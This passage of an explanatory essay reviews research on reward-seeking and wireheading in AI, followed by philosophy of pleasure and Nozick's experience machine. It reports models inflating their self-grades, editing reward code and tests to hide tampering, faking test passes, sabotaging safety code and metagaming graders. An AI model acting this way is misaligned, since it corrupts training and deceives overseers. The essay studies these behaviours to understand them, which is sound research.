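The strongest reply concerns training that starts from a pretrained language model, a case Turner said he had not yet analysed. The AI in his example begins without the concept of a reward. A language model has already been trained on text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, probably including essays about AIs that seize their reward signals. Even on its first attempt, its reasoning may therefore include what the grader will check, and training can reinforce that reasoning like any other. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

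*When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites the writer Gwern's broader objection that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms. This seems right for a planner like AIXI but is less clear for a language model trained by policy gradient.

Cohen's argument about unfamiliar video games also gains force as developers train one model on many kinds of task. Turner himself allows that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward in every task, but each specialised habit only in its own. *Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model. Suppose the model reasons about reward in a share $p$ of its attempts and gets an average reward of $R$ when it does and $L$ when it doesn't. Its expected reward is $pR+(1-p)L$. If $p$, $R$ and $L$ are all equally easy to train, and each follows the usual S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, the pushes from training on reward-seeking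 and on ordinary skill are respectively

$$p(1-p)(R-L)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

With made-up values of $p$ = 0.01, $R$ = 0.6 and $L$ = 0.4, training strengthens ordinary skill 120 times as much as it strengthens thinking about reward. A model trained on a single task would get good at it long before it made a habit of thinking about reward. But if the model trains on 120 tasks, and thinking about reward carries over between them while the skills don't, all 120 tasks strengthen the same habit, and it starts out growing as fast as each separate skill. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to outpace the separate skills.

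This depends on reward-seeking being helpful and carrying over better than ordinary skills do. Neither is certain, and *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details too seriously. A model can also get high reward without representing reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation.

### When a model grades itself

If a model grades its own work, it doesn't have to stumble on a hidden button. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first derive a condition under which controlling the measurement strictly beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes. They assume that:

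- some action $a_w$ gives an expected reward of 1 in every state;
- no task action has an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1;
- $a_w$ is always available.

Taking $a_w$ forever has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. A task action gives at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now, and the best possible behaviour afterwards adds at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is therefore at least

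$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

With a limit of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, one step of honest work reduces the best possible return from 10 to 9.6.

Unlike the earlier cases, this one assumes that tampering is certain to work, nobody interferes, and nothing can destroy the agent, so the result holds for every discount factor. This case corresponds to Ring and Orseau's delusion box when the agent is sure that the box exists.

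Africa and Ting apply this condition to a model that produces an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, where the grade is the reward. The model should always give itself a 1. But the condition doesn't predict what will happen to the answers, because a good answer and nonsense earn the same reward if both are graded 1.

They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In *Control*, the model only answers, and an external measure of quality sets the reward. In *Honest*, the model also grades itself, but the grade doesn't affect the reward. In *Selfgrade*, the grade is the reward. Honest and Selfgrade use the same two-step prompt, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade sets the reward, not from self-grading itself.

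The models had three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Accuracy on the summaries was measured by overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method of the kind Turner's essay covers.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting describe the accuracy under Selfgrade as stagnating, so the model seems to have failed to learn rather than lost a skill. Mistral inflated its grades under Selfgrade but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, which is possible because inflating a grade doesn't require a wrong answer.

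On summaries, grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade earned no reward. Making the grade the reward therefore added roughly 0.37 to existing overconfidence. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest, so the reward accounts for nearly all of it.

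Africa and Ting suggest that grade inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because the certain reward from a high grade looks more attractive when an honest grade would be low. A simpler explanation may be that low scores leave more room for inflation. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20 on average, while one that scores 0.05 on summaries can inflate them by up to 0.95.

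This is wireheading in the strict sense, and the experiment isolates its cause well, but it is weak evidence that the models desire reward. The models already gave high grades sometimes, and the algorithm reinforced those grades, so the models gave more of them. Turner's account predicts this, and it would happen even if nothing in the network represented reward. Evidence of a goal would require giving the trained model a different way to raise its reward and seeing whether the model used it.

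### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to that in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from telling users what they wanted to hear about politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task that, unlike those in training, let it edit the code that computed its reward.

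The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those it also changed the tests so that nobody would notice. A model trained only to be helpful, without the gameable tasks, didn't tamper once in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model to stop gaming the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

A model can generalize from gaming to a kind of tampering that no trainer rewarded, which one might not expect from a strict reading of "reward reinforces what came before it." But the model could have tampered in every trial, and it did so in fewer than 0.2% of them. A model that mainly sought reward would presumably have tampered far more often.

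*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) is a later study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training that they knew were open to such cheating. One trick was to end the test program early with the code for success, so that the grader recorded a pass although the tests had never finished. This counts as tampering because it falsifies the data behind the reward.

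As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in training. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, but this wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The effect of rewarding the same cheating evidently depended on the instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward simply creates a desire for more reward, and fits better with the view that training strengthens whatever the model was "thinking" when it cheated.

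### Loops and buckets in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine small grid worlds from 2017 into text for language models. Five have an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead use a bucket that makes them all look watered. This is a small version of the delusion box. The table gives average results for models that had no training on the task.

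| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models got more observed reward than they had earned. But Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum observed reward at about 55. Even if that is too high for their shortened episodes of 50 steps, none of the models seems to have stayed at the bucket.

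The prompts also didn't mention a goal or a reward, so a model at the bucket may not have known what it was supposed to do. Çağatan and Zhao checked for this kind of confusion in another world, a boat race in which the agent gets reward for crossing arrows but is meant to complete laps. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They stress that this is still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without the instruction, but the 31-point gain suggests that confusion explained a good deal of the low score. Confusion can also make a model look safe. In a world with an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on accepting shutdown because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

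Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on four of the worlds. In the boat race, all four learned to step on and off one arrow instead of completing laps. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a longer memory did not fix the exploits in the worlds where the researchers tried them.

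They blame exploration, since the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward at once and then never try a full lap. They may well be right, but the reward also gave the models little incentive to change. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed nearly perfect laps and got an observed reward of only about 24, barely more than looping earned. The trained models, unlike Metoyer's, were therefore close to optimal by the reward they received, and their reward signal was intact. The tomato world wasn't one of the four, so the training results don't show whether these models would have learned to use the bucket.

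### Thinking about the grader

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it is aiming at its score, so they have turned to the reasoning it writes out. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that reason about the grader's criteria and search for files with names like "grader.py". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this metagaming, a term that covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased in its o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities.

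A reply under *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* says that in ordinary jobs such as fixing bugs, the reasoning is often just as "obsessed" with what the grader might check, although some environments produced almost none of it. The reply does not settle whether the model cares about the grader for its own sake. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that during such training, a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

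What a model writes about reward is ambiguous evidence of its goals. "To get a high score, I should do this" might express a goal, or it might be a loose way of saying "to do this well". In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore tested whether a model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about its grader. They trained the model on made-up documents saying either that the grader rewards finishing the task or that it rewards honesty, then measured how often the model chose the option that a task-focused grader would favour. For an early snapshot of the model, the rate was 40% after the documents about finishing the task and 24% after those about honesty. For a later snapshot, the rate after the honesty documents was only 9%, and the gap between the two rates was far wider. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can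 increase reward-seeking.

This is the best evidence so far that some models adapt to what they think will score well, but it doesn't show that they value the score itself. OpenAI counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or pursues approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification.

Others doubt that models are pursuing any goal here. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that Anthropic's Opus behaves as though driven by an overpowering urge. Its author finds it nearly impossible to get Opus to act on observations that should matter to a model trying to satisfy a user or fool a judge. One of the researchers behind the documents experiment replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and that OpenAI's models are the clearest example. Both could be right, since they have different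 models in mind.

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to understand how they were scored. An agent might want to understand its scoring to raise its score or to find out what the task requires, and neither amounts to enjoying a maximal reward once it has one.

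### A goal without a lever

Seeking a score is also very different from endless self-stimulation. Olds's rats could press the lever again a second later, but a language model in training typically gets one score at the end of each attempt. Once it has secured the top score, it can't get any more reward from that attempt. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the classic reward-seeker as caring only about the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Such a model has no reason to protect its reward long into the future, though it might if it regarded its whole deployment as a single long episode.

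It is unclear what a reward-seeking model would do after release, when it no longer gets any reward. Redwood considers it quite plausible that the model would act as though it were still in training, however strong the evidence that it wasn't. Another kind of reward-seeker would give more weight to its other motives, good or bad, as it became convinced that nobody was scoring it.

Redwood also proposes what it calls an honest test for models that seek reward for its own sake. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training inside a sealed-off computer system and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept, even if it knew that the developers might then decide not to release it. A model that reliably chose to do this over finishing a task would meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser.

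However, the model may not believe the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If they do train it on such tests, it may learn to distrust them. A model whose main goal is to stay in use would turn the reward down to avoid discovery. A refusal therefore proves little, and even if the model accepts, it might do so only because it thinks the testers expect it to.

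Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving a model of this kind what it wants, because a high score takes almost no resources to provide. In return, the model might be more willing to reveal its unintended motives and more helpful with work that is hard to check. The offer would fail if each high score left the model wanting another, like the rats in Olds's experiment that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains.

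## Would endless reward be good for the agent?

Redwood Research's idea of offering a model high scores as an incentive relies only on what the model will do to get them, so it could work even if the model enjoyed nothing. People still describe wireheading machines as addicts or as blissful. Everitt and colleagues call one of their formal agents "hedonistic", but the word describes only how the agent scores future steps. "Hedonic" fits a machine only if the machine has feelings and reward makes them pleasant. Even then, a good life may require more than pleasure.

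### A number and a feeling

A program doesn't need feelings to learn from reward or to choose its actions by it. A rat with an electrode in its brain can already feel, so the current may well produce a sensation, but we can't infer from this whether a robot feels anything when it writes a 1 into its memory.

In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) asks what would have to be true for training to affect an AI system's experience. He assumes, without claiming it, that such systems are conscious. He also assumes that a process in a machine feels like the human brain process that does the same job. He then needs to know which process determines how good the experience is.

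Measuring a robot's pleasure by the size of its reward runs into a problem, because the reward can grow without changing what the robot does. Suppose a designer adds 5 to every reward and has the robot's learning program subtract 5 before using it. The robot behaves exactly as before, yet with a discount factor of 0.99 its return has risen by 500. The designer could also leave the machine alone and reinterpret the bits it stores, since people decide how to read them. In Thomas's example, the same 32 bits represent about 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> in one standard encoding and the letters "asdf" in another. If a robot's pleasure depended on the size of its reward, an onlooker could make the robot happier by reading its memory differently.

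One way out is to suppose that some encoding is the true one. Thomas prefers to look for a measure that stays the same however we read the bits, and suggests how strongly training reinforces what the agent has just done:

$$L=\frac{\text{probability of the action after the update}}{\text{probability of the action before the update}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the update encouraged the action, and a ratio below 1 means it discouraged it. By this measure, maximal reward has no special benefit for a wireheading agent that has finished learning, because its policy no longer changes and the ratio is 1 at every step.

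The measure also suggests that developers could improve an agent's experience without changing what it learns. An agent can learn to prefer the better of two actions if training encourages both but encourages the better one more. Thomas tested a bias towards encouragement on a small grid. The average return was −14.53 without the bias and −14.19 with a strong one. He warns that even a small bias can do serious harm in worlds where the agent's first preferences are misleading. All of this depends on his assumptions, and he calls the question speculative.

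### Happiness as a pleasant surprise

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, leave consciousness aside and separate happiness from pleasure. They treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure. Happiness is how much better things turn out than the agent expected:

$$\text{happiness}=r+\gamma\hat V_{\text{after}}-\hat V_{\text{before}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $\hat V_{\text{before}}$ is the return it expected before this step, and $\hat V_{\text{after}}$ is the return it expects from now on. The result has two parts. The *payout* is the reward above what the agent expected for this step, and the *good news* is the discounted improvement in its expectations about later rewards. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small payout, but the news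 is terrible, so she is unhappy.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the cleaning robot that earns 0.6 a step has an expected return of 6 from cleaning and 10 from wireheading, which fixes its reward at 1 a step.

| What happens in this step | Reward | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cleans, as it expected to | 0.6 | 0.6 + 5.4 − 6 = 0 |
| It unexpectedly manages to fix its reward at 1 | 1 | 1 + 9 − 6 = 4 |
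| It receives the fixed reward, on every later step | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Its owner repairs it and it goes back to cleaning | 0.6 | 0.6 + 5.4 − 10 = −4 |

The robot is happy once, when it discovers the trick. After that it receives the highest possible reward at every step, and its happiness is zero, the same as when it was cleaning. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. They connect this with evidence that lottery winners tend to return to their earlier level of happiness.

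They also prove that an agent's expected happiness can't be positive if it has learned the value of the best policy but follows another one. Suppose the robot knows that tampering is worth 10 and still has the chance to tamper, but has to keep cleaning. Its happiness is then 0.6 + 9 − 10 = −0.4 at every step. So a well-informed agent doesn't become happy by wireheading, though it may be unhappy if it knows about wireheading and doesn't do it.

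The possibility of death complicates the result. The wireheading agent discussed earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of destruction after each step, expects a return of about 50.3. Because that expectation allows for the danger, each step it survives goes slightly better than expected, and its happiness is about 0.5. If something destroys it, its happiness on that step is about −49, which brings the average back to zero. But a program that no longer runs doesn't register the loss. It would therefore have been happy at every step it lived through, while a perfectly safe agent in the same loop would never be happy. This implies that a constant threat of destruction makes a life better, which is hard to believe.

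Low expectations cause a similar problem. An agent that always expects a return of zero and always receives a reward of 1 has a happiness of 1 at every step. Daswani and Leike reply that such an agent wouldn't act sensibly, and that an agent trying to maximise its happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner. The first reply is weaker for a wireheading agent, which may have little left to do.

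The definition isn't clearly better than plain reward at predicting how people feel, either. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles, and said every few rounds how happy they were. The definition's average correlation with the players' answers was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that adds up rewards. Daswani and Leike call this result inconclusive because players could expect to win little on average, which makes the two models' predictions similar. They also concede that the definition doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others.

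On this definition, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change an agent's happiness once its expectations have adjusted. But Thomas shows that an onlooker can still make the agent count as happier by interpreting its expectations differently. He also questions the evidence from dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to the difference between expected and received reward, which is close to what the formula measures. That would support the definition if dopamine produced pleasure, but it may not.

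### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish *wanting* a reward (being driven to pursue it) from *liking* it (enjoying it). The two usually go together, but experimenters can separate them. Thomas quotes a summary by Berridge and Morten Kringelbach of work on a small region of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Injecting certain opioids there doubled animals' pleasure reactions to the taste of sugar. Dopamine stimulation in the same spot made the animals just as eager to eat but had no effect on those reactions. Kringelbach and Berridge suggest that an addict can similarly come to want a drug that they neither like nor expect to like.

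Olds's rats pressed a lever thousands of times an hour, or ran across an electrified grid, to get brain stimulation. This shows how much they wanted the stimulation, but not whether they enjoyed it. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) notes that they may have felt pure craving with no enjoyment at all, though rats that enjoyed the stimulation would have pressed the lever too.

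People can at least tell us what stimulation feels like. The Next Web recounts that two of Heath's patients, known as B-10 and B-12, reported both extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat the stimulation. But Heath also concluded that patients stimulate some sites for reasons other than pleasure. Yampolskiy reports a belief that direct stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible and that our appetite for it is insatiable. An insatiable appetite is poor evidence of pleasure, because a person who wanted the stimulation without liking it would also keep seeking it.

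In a typical learning program, reward functions like wanting, since it makes the program pursue things. Nothing in the program corresponds as closely to liking. If Thomas is right that similar processes feel similar, a reward maximiser's experience might be closer to craving than to bliss.

### The case for permanent bliss

Suppose the reward does feel good. *Hedonism* about well-being is the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the one living it, and only suffering makes it bad. If hedonism is true, the best possible life is one with a secure, lasting supply of the strongest possible pleasure. The pleasure's duration matters as well as its intensity, so a hedonist could still advise a cleaning robot to keep cleaning if wireheading would get it destroyed much sooner.

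The usual complaint is that wireheads do nothing useful. Yampolskiy collects several replies:

- Pleasure and motivation are closely related, so wireheads might be *more* active and productive than other people. Even somebody who sees no value in happiness for its own sake could then use wireheading to get more done.
- It might help people with depression, and people could use it temporarily for rest or training.
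- If machines could supply almost unlimited wealth, people who chose permanent bliss would no longer be a burden on anyone.

The claim about productivity is a guess, and the behaviour of rats that skipped their only meal of the day counts against it. Much depends on whether the pleasure responds to what the person does. The philosopher David Pearce, who argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, prefers lives that vary between degrees of well-being to a uniform high. Pleasure that rises and falls with events gives a person a reason to prefer one event to another, which a fixed maximum would remove.

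The Next Web describes a 1975 philosophy paper whose author imagines warehouses full of people wearing "pleasure helmets", then a "super-pleasure helmet" that also simulates meaningful experiences, such as writing a symphony. The author could find nothing to object to, because "perfect seeming is the same as being".

### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick had given the best-known objection a year earlier, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life. He thought we want to *do* certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

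He is arguing against every view, including hedonism, on which only your mental states affect how well your life goes. On such a view, two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside are equally good, even if one person wrote the novel and the other only had the experience of writing it.

Nozick's experience machine resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box more than it resembles an electrode. His point about reality therefore applies mainly to a robot that falsifies its camera images, and much less to one that writes its reward number directly. His point about doing things applies to both robots, because neither has cleaned anything.

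Yampolskiy quotes a similar complaint about a civilization of wireheads, which would have maximum happiness but no art, love or scientific discovery. A hedonist can answer that these are valuable because people enjoy them. Monotony is a weaker objection. If sameness dulls the pleasure, the pleasure wasn't maximal, and a designer could add variety or remove the need for it. Yampolskiy also quotes a science-fiction story in which a superintelligence concludes that the human brain isn't suited to constant pleasure and offers to redesign people.

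### Would you unplug?

Most people's reluctance to plug into an experience machine may have little to do with caring about reality. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) suggests that it reflects *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer the life one already has just because one has it. He tested this by reversing the scenario, in wording partly quoted in a blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022). In the reversed version, you are told that you have been living in an experience machine by mistake, because somebody else was supposed to be connected. You can return to your real life, or stay connected and have the memory of this conversation removed.

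De Brigard put this choice to 72 American undergraduates. Those who were told nothing about their real lives divided almost evenly between leaving and staying. Only 13% of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison wanted to go back, compared with half of those told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

If people valued contact with reality above all else, far more of them should have left. De Brigard concludes that the usual reaction to Nozick's story isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality. The results don't support hedonism either, since an artist with millions in Monaco presumably has a very pleasant life, and half the students turned it down for the life they knew. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 24 people.

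A more sensible reason for staying connected is to keep one's relationships. The blog post points out that people in Nozick's version may refuse because they don't want to abandon those who depend on them, and that the reversed story removes this worry. But in the reversed story, anyone who unplugs loses every friend and relative they have known. According to *Experience machine experiments*, a later survey, Basil Smith has argued that a wish to keep these relationships could explain de Brigard's results and would be perfectly rational. Smith's own experiments suggest that this wish does make the bias look larger than it is, though they probably don't show that it explains all of it. Later survey work also found that relationships matter a great deal to people's choices.

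The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Experience Machine* describes a revisionist trend that has undermined confidence in Nozick's argument. It also discusses an "expertise objection" to that trend, roughly that trained philosophers' judgements about such cases deserve more weight than students'. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another possible cause of people's reluctance to enter the machine, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. The surveys weaken one piece of evidence that reality matters, but they can't show that it doesn't matter, because people's choices might be both biased and correct.

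### What the agent wanted

Tomasik explains the refusal by noting that many of our desires are about things other than our own experience, so he doesn't need to give reality any special value. In one of his examples, a parent gives their own happiness a weight of 1 and the happiness of each of two children a weight of 0.5. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all three have a happiness of 6, for a weighted total of 12. The machine would raise the parent's happiness to 10, but the neglected children's would fall to 1 each, lowering the total to 11, so the parent refuses. Once inside, the parent would have no regrets, because the machine would make them believe the children were fine.

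Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the same way when it declines to rewrite its utility function. Tomasik connects the issue to a dispute between hedonistic utilitarians, who count only how a life feels, and preference utilitarians, who count everything an agent wants, including things it will never experience.

If what is good for an agent is having its preferences satisfied, endless reward is the best thing that could happen to a pure reward maximiser, which wants nothing else, even if it feels nothing. For a hedonist, the reward is good for the agent only if it feels pleasant. The two views can also conflict over an agent that wants the floor itself to be clean. If somebody fixed its reward at the maximum against its will, and the reward felt wonderful, a hedonist would say that its life had improved, but by the agent's own preferences its life would have got worse, because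 the floor would still be dirty.
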